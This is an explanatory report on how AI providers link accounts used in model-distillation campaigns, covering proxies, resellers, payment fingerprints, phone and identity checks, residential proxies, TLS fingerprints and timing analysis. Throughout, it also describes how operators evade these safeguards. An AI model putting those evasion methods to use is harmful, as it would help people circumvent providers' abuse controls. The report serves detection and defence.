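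Routing services can also sit between the operator and its own users. Many of the conversations that Xiaomi replayed to Claude had first reached Xiaomi through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. A request from a programmer in Berlin could therefore pass through a router to Xiaomi's model, be stored in Xiaomi's records and later reach Claude through a proxy service. The programmer would have dealt only with the router and would not know that the request had ended up at Anthropic.

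An operator can combine several of these routes. CyberInsider's coverage of the joint advisory describes centralised systems that direct requests, software that removes identifying metadata, and automatic failover, which moves traffic to another route when a provider blocks the first. The central system can send some requests through a proxy service and others through a cloud company, much as a dispatcher divides requests among keys, and change the proportions when a route stops working.

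Failover may suggest that two sets of accounts share an operator, if one set stops at the moment of a ban and the other starts sending similar requests minutes later. But only someone who can see both routes will notice. Anthropic, for example, can't see what an operator sends to OpenAI, which Axios reports also accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation attacks in early 2026.

According to CyberInsider, the advisory recommends that providers monitor for warning signs including business-sized traffic from consumer subscriptions, new accounts that reach their usage limits immediately, automated activity around the clock, and shared accounts active from several network addresses. These signs are better for finding shared or resold accounts than for identifying distillation. A legitimate new customer who leaves a coding agent running overnight could easily show two of them.

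An operator can hide a lot by combining routes, as one case unrelated to distillation shows. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The platform sent its traffic through US servers and used a service with zero data retention, which means that nobody stores the prompts and answers afterwards. Many companies with confidential data want this for ordinary reasons. The platform's developers separately used Claude through resellers and fake accounts to build and maintain their software. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

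### What the developer can see on each route

The table shows which signals each route normally leaves with the model's developer. The entries are inferences from how the routes work, and individual contracts may differ. Zero data retention is a storage arrangement that can apply to several of the other routes. It allows automatic checks while the model is answering, but investigators can't compare prompts across accounts later.

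| Access route | Identity and payment | Network and device | Timing | Prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | The account holder's, which may be false or stolen | The server that sends the requests, often a proxy service's | Every request | Visible |
| Subscription | The subscriber's, even if many people share the login | The apps, browsers or proxy servers that use the login | Every request | Visible |
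| Cloud platform | Mostly with the cloud company | Mostly with the cloud company | Depends on what the cloud company shares | Depends on the contract |
| Third-party app or aggregator | The app company's, not the user's | The app company's servers | Every request, with all the app's users mixed together | Visible if the app uses the developer's own API |
| Zero data retention | Same as the underlying route | Same as the underlying route | Same as the underlying route | At most while the model is answering |

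## Sign-up, payment and identity records as links

When someone opens an account for a provider's own API or subscriptions, the provider receives an e-mail address, usually a phone number and a payment card, and sometimes the name of an organisation. It can compare these records with those of other accounts before the new account sends any requests. If an account merchant opened the account, though, a match may lead to the merchant rather than to the company that now uses it.

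### E-mail addresses, and why rare matches count for more

Some mail services deliver several spellings of an address to the same mailbox, so a provider converts e-mail addresses to a standard form before comparing them. Two accounts that use the same mailbox very probably share an owner. But new mailboxes are free, and Stripe's *Free trial abuse* describes disposable e-mail services that generate unlimited addresses without verification. The provider can therefore often compare only the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign.

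The fewer people use an e-mail domain, the more strongly it links two accounts that share it. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes an AI video company where bots attempted more than 105,000 sign-ups in about three years. The most common domain among its sign-ups was qq.com, a popular Chinese e-mail service, and the list also included obscure disposable domains. Suppose that of a million new accounts, 200,000 use the popular service and 12 use one obscure domain (these numbers are invented). An account on the popular service has a one in five chance of sharing its domain with another account picked at random. For an account on the obscure domain, the chance is about one in 91,000, so coincidence is a much less likely explanation for a match there. The same reasoning applies to every other record on the sign-up form, and a provider can turn it into a formula that adds up the evidence from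 several matches.

A rare match can still have an innocent explanation. The 12 accounts may belong to the staff of a 12-person company, or to strangers who all use the same disposable e-mail service to avoid marketing e-mail. It helps to know what kind of domain it is. Lin and Wang say in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe, a payments company, can recognise domains that are new or temporary. An operator can avoid the comparison by using a large mail service, because millions of other accounts share its domain.

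The part of an email address before the @ sign is weaker evidence. The reseller's account that drafted the orthopoxvirus grant application had a randomly generated address created shortly before use, but privacy services generate random addresses for honest people too. Anthropic had better evidence in that case because the operator had logged in through proxies that a banned account farm also used.

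### Phone numbers

Phone numbers are easy to compare once the provider converts them to international format. A match proves that somebody could read text messages sent to that number when each account was opened. Families and small firms share phones, and two strangers can have the same number a year apart because mobile companies reassign old numbers.

Many services limit how many accounts one phone number can open. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) found that Google allowed two accounts per number. Amazon allowed one, and removing the number from an account did not free it for another. Limits like these force an operator to get more numbers, but under a limit of one, no two accounts ever share a number, so the provider can't use shared numbers to link them. It can still use rejected attempts to reuse a number, if it keeps a record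 of them.

Extra phone numbers are cheap in most countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of what sellers charge to receive one verification text for a buyer. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. The index covers more than 500 platforms, mostly social media and commercial ones, so the price for a particular AI provider could be quite different.

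A purchased verification doesn't always work. The Cambridge researchers successfully verified fake US Facebook accounts in 21% of attempts with one large seller and over 90% with another. If both charged $0.26 and neither refunded failures, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and at most $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Sellers can get thousands of virtual numbers from companies that supply them to businesses, but many platforms block these numbers, which often carry data identifying the supplier. A physical SIM from an ordinary mobile company is much harder to distinguish from a normal customer's.

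A seller can also use one SIM's number once on each of hundreds of platforms, without the number appearing twice on any one of them.

### How a provider recognises a card it never sees

Most online businesses leave card numbers with a payment processor and see only a masked version, such as the first six and last four digits. These digits are not enough to show that two accounts used the same card, because the six hidden digits of a 16-digit number allow a million combinations, of which 100,000 pass the arithmetic check built into card numbers.

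Payment processors can give providers a card fingerprint, a string of characters that is the same whenever the same card number is used. Gr4vy, a payments company, makes a 64-character fingerprint with a hash function, a calculation that always turns the same input into the same string and is impractical to reverse. Card numbers are short enough that a thief could hash every possible one and look up the results, so Gr4vy includes a secret key in the calculation to prevent this. Stripe offers a similar fingerprint and gives the example of checking whether two customers signed up with the same card.

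These fingerprints can only be matched within one system. Gr4vy's can't be compared with another company's, and Stripe's *Adds fingerprint property to card payout methods* (2026) describes a fingerprint that is specific to one merchant. Two AI companies therefore can't find a shared card by exchanging fingerprints, though a processor that serves both can identify it. Lin and Wang say Stripe's model uses payment histories from its entire network, including whether a card has led to failed charges elsewhere.

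Digital wallets such as Apple Pay cause missed matches because they can replace the card number with a substitute. The same card then has one fingerprint when a customer types in the number and another when the customer pays by wallet. The card industry addresses this with the Payment Account Reference, which Mastercard's *Payment Account Reference Inquiry* describes as a mostly random 29-character value that corresponds to one card number and its substitutes. EMVCo, which defines the standard, lists fraud screening among the reference's uses. But Gr4vy warns that the reference is not always available, since it depends on what the payment service sends back.

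### One card or one issuer

A shared payment card is strong evidence that two accounts are connected, because whoever paid for each one had the card's details. The connection may be harmless, such as a parent paying for two children or an agency paying for its clients. A company that pays for 30 engineers' accounts with one card would look like a pool of 30 accounts used for extraction.

Virtual cards prevent a fingerprint match between accounts, because a virtual-card company can give one customer many card numbers that draw on the same balance, and each number has its own fingerprint. Mastercard assigns one reference to each card number, so the references would probably differ too. The accounts still share an issuer, and the first digits of a card number identify the bank or brand behind it. Lin and Wang say that Stripe uses these digits to recognise virtual-card brands.

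A shared card issuer is much weaker evidence of a link between accounts than a shared card. Suppose that 30,000 of a provider's customers use one virtual-card brand and 5,000 of them belong to a campaign. Linking every pair of accounts that use the brand would produce about 450 million links, but only 12.5 million of them (2.8%) would join two campaign accounts. The other customers might be freelancers who want a spending limit, or people whose local cards don't work abroad.

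A shared payment card is good evidence that accounts belong together, but finding no shared card does little to rule out a link. In two campaigns that Anthropic disclosed, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, while Alibaba's first pool of accounts used virtual cards and disposable e-mail addresses. Anthropic does not say how many of DeepSeek's accounts shared a card, or whether every Alibaba account had its own. If every one did, a search for repeated cards would have missed Alibaba's campaign, which was much larger than DeepSeek's.

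The Alibaba pattern also fits many people who have nothing to do with extraction. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes ordinary users who open accounts with Western AI companies using foreign phone numbers and international payment methods. Many complain on Chinese social media that Anthropic suspended them without warning. They may well be breaking Anthropic's regional rules, but a provider would be wrong to link their accounts to Alibaba's pool.

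### Stolen cards and keys

When someone pays with a stolen card, the billing record can accurately describe the cardholder instead of the person using the account. Anthropic investigated a French-speaking criminal who ran an online shop for stolen card records. The records came with the cardholders' personal details and a map of their addresses, so a buyer could fill in a billing form correctly. If the cardholder already paid for Claude with that card, the card fingerprint would link the cardholder's account to the buyer's.

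The match is still useful for finding the thief's other accounts. *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* (Bakouch) describes fraudsters who spread their use of stolen cards over several accounts to delay detection. The provider has to link the fraudulent accounts that used the card without implicating its owner. This is easier after the owner disputes the charge, but the dispute may take weeks to arrive, and an extraction campaign can collect many answers in that time.

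Accounts used through stolen API keys are even harder to link, because the thief doesn't open them. The same criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Keys found this way would belong to accounts that unrelated companies had opened years apart, so comparing sign-up records would reveal no link. The provider's best response is usually to cancel the key and warn its owner. Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire, so that a stolen copy soon stops working.

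### Creation times, organisations and programmes

Accounts registered in bulk often appear close together in time and resemble each other in other ways. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that uses these similarities to find fake accounts on WeChat. The system scores each pair of new accounts on how synchronised their registrations are and whether they share unusual features, then connects the similar pairs. Fake accounts end up with many connections to each other, while most genuine accounts have few or none.

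WeChat used the system daily, and it flagged about 400,000 of every million new accounts. The company's security team checked the results by hand and found precision of over 96%, which still allows up to 16,000 wrongly flagged accounts per million new ones. The method in a related WeChat study, *Study of Wechat Sybil Detection* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2021), had 96% precision and 60% recall, so it missed two in five fake accounts.

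An AI provider should expect lower precision, because fewer of its new accounts are likely to be fake. Bakouch says that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies on Stripe's network are linked to people opening multiple accounts. In an interview, Every's *How Stripe is building for an agent native world*, a Stripe executive put the share at about 7%. Stripe's product page describes the one in six as bad actors whom Stripe already knows, which is a broader group and may explain the difference. (Stripe sells protection against this kind of abuse, so it has a reason to prefer the larger number.)

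If the system in daily use also had 60% recall, the WeChat figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 4.4% of honest accounts. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, about 73% of the accounts flagged at an AI provider would be fake if one in six new accounts were fake, and 50% if 7% were. Most of these fake accounts probably belong to people who want another free trial. If campaign accounts made up 1% of sign-ups, at most about 12% of flagged accounts would belong to campaigns.

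Creation times can also link people who only received the same instruction, such as students whose teacher tells the class to sign up during a lesson. An operator can weaken the signal by opening accounts gradually and holding them in reserve, or by paying strangers to open them. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who bought 2,290 YouTube accounts from online pieceworkers for about $252, or 11 cents each. Because real people made these accounts, methods that look for a single creator would not work. The job site also let clients spread the work over time. Some clients undid this by telling every worker to use the same password, a very rare match, but one that a provider can't easily search for if it stores passwords securely.

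Organisation names are the weakest of these records, because a customer can usually type anything. A provider can standardise spelling and look for near-matches, but matching names don't always mean that the accounts are coordinated. Students may all enter the name of their university, and separate departments of a large company may not know about each other's accounts. The operators of the fake dating apps on Claude had many throwaway organisations. A business registration number is better, since it is unique and the provider can check it against an official register. But it proves only that the company exists, and MiniMax's alleged proxy service ran through a real shell company.

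Providers also have records of which accounts used a discount programme, but thousands of honest customers may use the same programme. A shared programme helps link accounts when they also share a rarer detail, such as the person who vouched for several applicants. Even then, the applicants may be start-ups that went through the same training scheme.

These programmes matter more for how much credit each account carries. One reseller that Okta examined filled its pool with new Amazon cloud accounts, which came with $100 of free credit each. Anthropic's credits for start-ups range from $25,000 to $100,000, so one successful application is worth at least 250 of those accounts. An operator who gets in needs fewer accounts and leaves fewer records to match. The provider can reasonably demand much more proof from an applicant for $25,000 of credit than from someone who wants a free trial.

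### Identity checks on suspicion

Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, it asks for a physical, government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI makes similar requests of some users, according to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity*.

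A passport number shared by two accounts would be an extremely rare match. It would prove that the same person passed the identity check for both accounts, but not that this person uses either of them. Anthropic promises to use the documents only to verify identity and to meet its legal and safety obligations, and its contractor Persona stores the images. It is unclear whether either company compares documents across accounts.

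The main benefit of a check is probably the burden it puts on the operator. It also gives an honest customer who looks suspicious a way to keep the account, which a ban does not. The provider can therefore act on weaker links than a ban would require, such as a virtual card combined with a disposable e-mail address.

The table applies the available prices to 25,000 accounts, about the number that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June. It assumes that every account must pass the check and every purchase works.

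| What the operator buys | Price per account | Cost for 25,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| UK phone verification | $0.10 | $2,500 |
| US phone verification | $0.26 | $6,500 |
| Japanese phone verification | $4.93 | $123,250 |
| A real person's identity | Up to $30 | Up to $750,000 |

The last price is a rough stand-in based on sales of iris scans. Qian reports that merchants collected the scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for Worldcoin, a project that uses them to register people, and that they sold for under $30. Spread over the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter, $750,000 is about 2.6 cents per exchange, compared with about 0.02 cents for US phone verification. The expense is real, but perhaps not prohibitive for a large company. If the provider checks only suspicious accounts, the operator can abandon those and pay only for replacements.

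Identity checks have also created a market for ways to pass them. Qian describes AI-generated documents and deepfakes that have fooled checks on other platforms, and agents who travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people to verify in person for accounts that somebody else then uses. If one recruit sells their identity to two merchants, a match on the document would link two unrelated pools of accounts. The recruits may suffer more than the operators, because criminals can reuse their faces to open fraudulent bank accounts and leave them with the legal consequences.

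Identity checks can also block honest users. Anthropic refuses expired documents, temporary paper IDs, student cards and driving licences stored on a phone. A person waiting for a replacement passport could fail, as could someone who has never had a photo ID. People with the right document can fail because of a blurry photo. They get several attempts and can then ask Anthropic for help, but Anthropic publishes no failure rate alongside these rules, so outsiders can't tell how many honest customers it turns away. OpenAI says it cannot make exceptions.

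Okta suggests that providers could require new customers to create a passkey, a login credential tied to a device. This check needs no documents, and a passkey is much harder to produce in bulk than an e-mail address. Okta, which sells passkey technology, says it has not yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks. That may only be because few services require them at sign-up, so fraudsters have had little reason to try.

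## Network addresses, devices and client software as links

Sign-up records describe an account only as it was when it was opened. Every later request adds evidence, because the provider needs an internet address to reply to, and the customer's software must send some details about itself to set up an encrypted connection. In February, Anthropic attributed all three campaigns partly through correlated addresses and request metadata, the details sent along with a prompt. It did not publish how many accounts each kind of evidence linked.

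Suppose a script on a rented server in Frankfurt sends a prompt. The provider sees the server's IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet. Public registers show which company holds that address, and commercial databases estimate where it is. The script starts the connection with a message listing the encryption methods and optional features it supports. This message begins the TLS handshake, named after the standard that encrypts most web traffic. The script then sends the prompt over the encrypted connection with headers, short labels that usually include the software's name and version.

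The table gives a rough idea of how each signal behaves.

| Signal | How the provider compares it | How long it lasts | Who else has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Exact match within a short period | Minutes on some proxies, years on some servers | Nobody, a household or thousands of strangers |
| Network owner | Same company | Until the customer changes supplier | All of that company's customers |
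| Apparent location | Same city or country | Until the traffic takes another route | Everyone in the area |
| TLS fingerprint | Exact match | Until an update changes the handshake | Everyone with the same software and settings |
| Request headers | Same versions or unusual combinations | Often until the next update | Very many people for a popular library, few for a custom program |
| Browser or device fingerprint | Close match on many features | Often weeks or months, with small changes | Anything from nobody to most owners of one phone model |

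### Shared addresses

Two accounts that use the same address on the same day may belong to one person or to unrelated people. IPv4, the older kind of address, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, so many internet companies have hundreds or thousands of subscribers share one. This practice, called carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), is common on mobile networks, and subscribers don't choose it or know about it. Universities and companies often do something similar by sending everyone's traffic through one gateway.

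In October 2025, Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, described how Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, learned to recognise CGNAT addresses, which internet providers share among many customers. They collected more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 that belonged to proxies or VPNs (services that send a customer's traffic out through their own servers), and nearly 900,000 that did not serve large groups. They labelled the addresses using network measurements, public records and their own VPN subscriptions, and trained a classifier on a sample of each address's web requests over 24 hours. They expected a large group of users to send requests from many kinds of browser to unrelated destinations, and a single busy server to send many similar requests.

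The classifier correctly labelled about 98% of address blocks that were not in its training data. Most of its errors were VPN and proxy addresses mislabelled as CGNAT, usually because neighbouring addresses belonged to ordinary broadband customers. It may be less accurate for carriers that leave no clues in public records, since the researchers had fewer ways to label those.

Giotsas and Fayed also found that Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from CGNAT addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses. A likely reason is that a crowd behind one address sends more requests than one person does. Automated traffic doesn't explain the difference, because the median share of requests that Cloudflare classed as automated was almost the same for both groups (4.8% and 4.7%), and the average was lower for CGNAT addresses (7% against 13.1%). An AI provider that linked accounts by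 address would probably also mistake a crowd for one user. This would harm the same people, many of them in Africa and South Asia, where more users share each address.

The number of false links grows quickly with the number of accounts that share an address. Linking every pair among 20 unrelated customers on one carrier address creates 190 links, and doing the same for 500 customers behind a university gateway creates 124,750. The provider can avoid most of these links by counting how many accounts it normally sees at each address and giving very little weight to addresses with many accounts.

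Many accounts behind one server may belong to a single campaign or to unrelated users, and knowing who owns the network helps to tell which. Five hundred accounts at a university are no surprise, but 500 on one rented server need an explanation. The server may belong to a software company whose customers supply their own keys for its product to use.

A server address can be a strong link between accounts while the operator keeps it. The studio behind the fake dating apps sent its API traffic through a proxy server in the United States, and Anthropic published that server's address so that others could look for it. The address is no longer a reliable link once the operator gives up the server, because the hosting company can rent the same address to somebody else.

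### Residential proxies

Residential proxies, which Alibaba used for its first pool, cause the opposite error by hiding the link between accounts that one operator runs from one machine. The provider sees only the address of the exit, which is the home device that forwards the request.

Accounts that draw their addresses from a large pool would rarely share one. As a rough calculation, suppose that 3,500 accounts each use one address a day, picked at random from a pool of 10 million. The accounts form about 6.1 million pairs, but an average of fewer than one pair a day would share an address. If each account used ten addresses a day, about 61 pairs would.

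Keeping records for longer doesn't help much if addresses rarely reappear. GreyNoise's *The Invisible Army* covers 4 billion sessions of internet attack traffic over 90 days to February 2026. Of the home addresses in that traffic, 78% appeared in only one or two sessions. The home labels are unreliable, because a check on a sample found that 38% of the supposed home connections were servers or scanners. GreyNoise also counted only visits to its own sensors, so the 78% does not measure how long a household keeps an address.

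A plausible location is weak evidence that an account is legitimate. Lumen, a network company that tracks proxy services, found a card fraudster in Vietnam who preferred proxy exits in the same US state as the owner of each stolen card. A provider that compared the billing address with the apparent location would have found nothing wrong.

When two accounts share a residential exit, the link is weak, because the same devices appear in the pools of many proxy services. IPinfo's *Why 79 Million Proxy IPs Don't Disappear After a Takedown* reports that 46% of residential proxy addresses were in more than one service's pool. Two strangers using different services could therefore go through the same device, such as a television, on the same afternoon. Cassar, writing for the security company Peakhour, similarly argues that a shared exit can show that a buyer's request passed through that device,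 but not why the buyer chose the route or whether the request was abusive.

A household whose connection serves as a proxy exit may also use the AI provider's service. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) warns that device owners' own legitimate traffic can be flagged or blocked. Lumen gives the example of a phone with hidden proxy software that joins a coffee shop's Wi-Fi, which makes the shop's address an exit too. Sundvall and Brunsdon, of the network-security company Infoblox, report that 65% of its customers had devices looking up internet names connected with residential proxies. This suggests that a list of proxy addresses will include many ordinary workplaces, although it doesn't prove that a proxy was running in each office.

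Such lists also go out of date. In June 2026, Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* measured how many addresses from NetNut, a large proxy network, appeared on rival networks in the next 14 days. The share was about 86% for addresses last seen on NetNut one or two days earlier and 37% for those last seen 14 to 30 days earlier. A provider that relied on a month-old list would miss many current exits and suspect people who had since been given a proxy's former address.

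### Measuring the hidden part of the route

A proxy makes a request travel further than its address suggests, and a server can sometimes measure the extra delay. Suppose the provider's server is in Virginia, the proxy's exit is a television in Ohio, and the operator's machine is in Singapore. A basic network message to the television and back takes 20 milliseconds. A message that only the operator's software can answer has to continue to Singapore, so it takes 250 milliseconds. For a customer who is actually in Ohio, both would take about 20 milliseconds.

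*CalcuLatency* (Ramesh, Winter and colleagues, 2024) proposed this comparison as a first step for labelling proxies that needs few resources. According to *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026), they found a gap that is typically under 50 milliseconds on a direct path and larger through a proxy. *BADPASS* (2022) tested a method based on network measurements for four months and concluded that it is practical for a server to distinguish direct requests from proxied ones.

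The method depends on distance, so it is weakest when the hidden part of the route is short. Xue and colleagues, whose research Lantern summarises, found this problem with proxies that people use to get round censorship. Their test recognised only about 20% of individual connections, mostly because the websites had copies of their content very close to the proxy. It recognised over 70% of visits, because each visit opens several connections and one revealing connection is enough. They measured the traffic from a different point in the network, so an AI provider shouldn't expect the same rates. But an account that opens hundreds of connections gives the provider many chances to measure.

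A large gap is evidence only of a proxy. Many people use VPNs for privacy, and many ordinary users in China need one to reach Western services. The measurement is probably most useful for identifying which addresses the provider should ignore when it compares accounts.

### What happened after Google's action against IPIDEA

On 28 January 2026, Google announced that it had acted against IPIDEA, one of the world's largest residential proxy networks. *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Google went to court to seize the domains that controlled the network's devices, and added automatic protection for Android users. IPIDEA had recruited devices through free VPNs and through software kits inside other companies' apps (The Hacker News, 2026). Each device contacted one server for a list of others, then asked those for traffic to forward. Google counted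 about 7,400 servers in this second layer. *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (Help Net Security) quotes Google's finding that more than 550 groups it tracks had used IPIDEA's exits in one week of January 2026.

IPIDEA recovered quickly, though estimates of the initial damage differ. GreyNoise estimates that the network lost 40% of its devices. Lumen's researchers told CyberScoop (*Despite multiple takedowns, botnets continue to grow*) that IPIDEA was back at nearly half strength within hours. Lumen's own analysis found that traffic fell by about a third and devices by about a quarter, and that both stayed down for months. By early July, Lumen was counting close to 10 million IPIDEA addresses a day, more than before Google acted. IPIDEA was linked to at least four other large proxy services, and Lumen thinks access to their devices helped it recover.

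A proxy researcher quoted in Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) said many buyers had meanwhile moved to NetNut. On 2 July, the FBI seized hundreds of domains connected with the network, with help from Google, Lumen and others. NetNut's parent company had earlier disputed that the network was a botnet (a collection of hijacked devices). Layer3 Intel had been seeing about 1.2 million NetNut addresses an hour, and within three days that number fell by 99.9%.

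Most of the devices stayed on the market. Of the addresses last seen on NetNut one or two days before it went offline, 79% reappeared on other networks within two weeks, slightly below the 86% in June. Layer3 Intel used such differences to estimate that the seizure removed about 1.06 million of the 33 million addresses NetNut had used in its last month. Cassar considers this better than a simple before-and-after count because it allows for normal turnover, but cautions that it is still an estimate. Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen proxy operators respond to such losses by buying capacity from competitors.

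An extraction campaign that loses one proxy network can therefore probably find another within days. The switch might briefly help a provider, because accounts that depended on NetNut had to stop or change routes over the same 60 hours or so. But so did all of NetNut's other customers, so the timing can narrow a search but doesn't show that any two accounts are linked.

### Fingerprints from the handshake

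The handshake that sets up an encrypted connection can stay the same when the network address changes. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) explains that many residential proxies appear to forward the encrypted connection without decrypting it. The provider then receives the handshake of the operator's own software, whichever home the connection came through.

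A TLS fingerprint turns the handshake into a short code that is easy to compare. In JA4, a widely used format, the first part records basic facts such as the TLS version and the number of encryption methods on offer. The rest is hashes of the lists of methods and features. JA4 sorts the lists before hashing them because some browsers shuffle their features on every connection, which would otherwise give one browser a huge number of fingerprints.

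GreyNoise recommends device fingerprints because they outlast changes of address, but its summary includes no figures for how long they last. A TLS fingerprint can stay the same until someone updates the software or changes its settings. An update can change the fingerprint of every account that uses the same program. If 300 accounts change from one rare fingerprint to another within a minute, one operator may have updated a shared client. Automatic updates can cause a similar change among unrelated accounts, though usually with a much more common fingerprint.

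The main weakness of a TLS fingerprint is that it identifies software, not the person using it. Suppose that 300,000 of a provider's million API accounts use the same release of its official Python library, with the same settings. They would all share a fingerprint, so a match between two of them would be almost no evidence that they had the same operator. A fingerprint that only 40 accounts share is more worth investigating, but the 40 may just be hobbyists who like the same obscure tool.

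Proxy services that resell model access connect to the provider through their own gateways, so the provider sees the gateway's handshake instead of one from the customer's software. That handshake can link accounts in a pool even when the gateway's traffic goes out through thousands of home internet connections. It can also link them to honest companies that run the same open-source gateway.

### Headers, and why API clients reveal so little

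Headers add detail about the same software. A provider's official library may attach its own version number, the programming language and the operating system. The library also determines much of the handshake, so the provider learns little more when both the headers and the handshake match than when only one does. Rare details are more useful, such as a header that a company's engineers added for their own records. In some cases, Anthropic has used request metadata to identify individual employees of a developer.

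The text of a request can also contain the name of a coding tool, but a relay may have copied that text from someone else. When Xiaomi replayed its customers' coding sessions to Claude, the prompts could have contained traces of the customers' tools, while the handshake and headers came from the software that sent the replay. A provider that linked accounts by the tool named in the prompt could connect Xiaomi's accounts with those of ordinary programmers who used the same tool.

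When someone opens a chat page in a web browser, the provider's scripts can read the screen size, time zone, language and installed fonts, and measure small differences in how the computer draws graphics. Each of these is common, but the combination, called a fingerprint, may be rare. The provider has to accept near matches, because the values change when someone updates the browser or plugs in a bigger screen. Identical devices are also a problem, because a school that buys 200 laptops of one model and installs the same software on them all may give 200 pupils nearly the same fingerprint.

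*Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) separates checks that run as scripts in the browser from checks on the server, such as address reputation and TLS fingerprints. Only the server checks are available for API traffic, because an API client receives text rather than a web page that could run a script. The client may have no screen, and it often runs on a cloud server started from a standard system image that thousands of unrelated customers also use.

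Somebody usually has to visit the provider's website to open an API account, add a payment card and create a key, and that visit can leave a browser fingerprint. The fingerprint may be the best device evidence the provider gets about the account, but like the other sign-up records, it may lead only to an account merchant.

### Forged and inconsistent values

Someone who controls the client can forge the values it reports, but to avoid detection, those values have to agree with one another and with evidence that is harder to change. If a request's headers describe Safari on an iPhone while its handshake matches a common Python library, at least one of them is misleading. Several accounts with the same unusual mismatch may be using the same altered software.

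Tools that alter a browser can leave traces that make it easier to recognise. *Detecting Bot Detection* describes browsers modified to record which features websites' scripts examined, and acknowledges that a sophisticated script could detect the modification.

Too much variety in fingerprints is also suspicious, because real customers cluster around popular devices. Suppose that 20% of a provider's users each share a fingerprint with at least a thousand others. In a random group of 50 accounts, about ten should have one of these common fingerprints, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 70,000. If 50 accounts that opened in the same hour all had unique fingerprints, software that generates random values would be a better explanation than luck. The calculation works only if the provider picked the group for a reason other than its fingerprints, since anyone who searches a million accounts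 for 50 unusual fingerprints will find them.

Legitimate users also produce unusual values. Some privacy browsers deliberately randomise what they report, so their users can look like a pool of accounts that does the same. Company security systems can also cause mismatches. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* describes proxies that intercept encrypted connections by impersonating the website, which works only if the user's device trusts the proxy's certificate. Many employers set up staff computers to trust such a certificate so that they can inspect traffic. The provider then sees an ordinary browser's headers with the security system's handshake. This mismatch appears for everyone in the company, often from a single address.

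## Request timing as a link, and tests that delay or throttle requests

An operator can give each account its own payment card, network address and software, but its dispatcher still has to assign each request to an account. Those assignments affect when each account's requests arrive and when the answers finish. The provider records both times for every account, including accounts that have nothing else in common.

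### Accounts that act at the same moment

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes how Facebook linked accounts by timing to act against people who sold Likes for Pages, the public profiles of companies and other organisations. A seller has a limited number of accounts and has to reuse them for many customers, so the system looks for a group of accounts that all liked the same set of Pages, with the Likes for each Page close together in time. The Likes for different Pages can be months apart, so resting the accounts between jobs doesn't help the seller avoid detection.

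Facebook keeps its real thresholds secret. In the researchers' example, 20 accounts become suspicious if they all like the same five Pages, with the likes on each Page falling within one week. A seller with 1,000 accounts could use all of them on the first four Pages without being flagged, but no more than 19 could like each later Page in any one week. Facebook could not impose a limit this strict on individual accounts, because an ordinary person may like several Pages in a day.

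In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014), Cao, Yang and colleagues extended the idea to log-ins, photo uploads and other actions with a system called SynchroTrap. Two actions match if they involve the same object, such as a Page or a network address, and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour. SynchroTrap divides the number of matching actions by the two accounts' total number of actions, counting each matching pair once. If two accounts each uploaded ten photos and eight of the uploads matched, the score would be 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap then groups accounts with high scores.

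In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 groups on Facebook and Instagram, with more than two million accounts in total. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and found precision of at least 99%. Discarding groups of fewer than 200 accounts helped keep false alarms low. Zhipu's 273 accounts would have narrowly met that minimum.

The accounts in such a group may belong to innocent people. Facebook investigated 22 randomly chosen CopyCatch groups and confirmed that all involved deceit. But malicious browser extensions had produced the Likes in 13, and fake accounts in only five. People whose accounts contributed lost some of their recent Likes and couldn't like any Pages for a month. An AI provider has a similar problem when a pool includes stolen keys.

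Cao and colleagues suggest that attackers act together because they rent machines for limited periods and have deadlines to meet. Both reasons could apply to extraction, and Anthropic reported synchronised traffic in DeepSeek's February campaign. But requests to a model don't share a public object the way Likes for a Page do. A provider could compare accounts by network address instead, but residential proxies would hide most matches. If it compared only request times, it would mostly link people who start work at the same hour.

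An operator can also spread the actions out over time. Cao and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how many accounts can act on one object without any two matching too closely. The limit is 35 accounts when a week is divided into seven one-day windows, and about 10^49 when it is divided into 168 one-hour windows. The true maximum may be much lower, but the limit calculated for one-hour windows is too high to be a useful guarantee.

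### Why a shared pool takes turns

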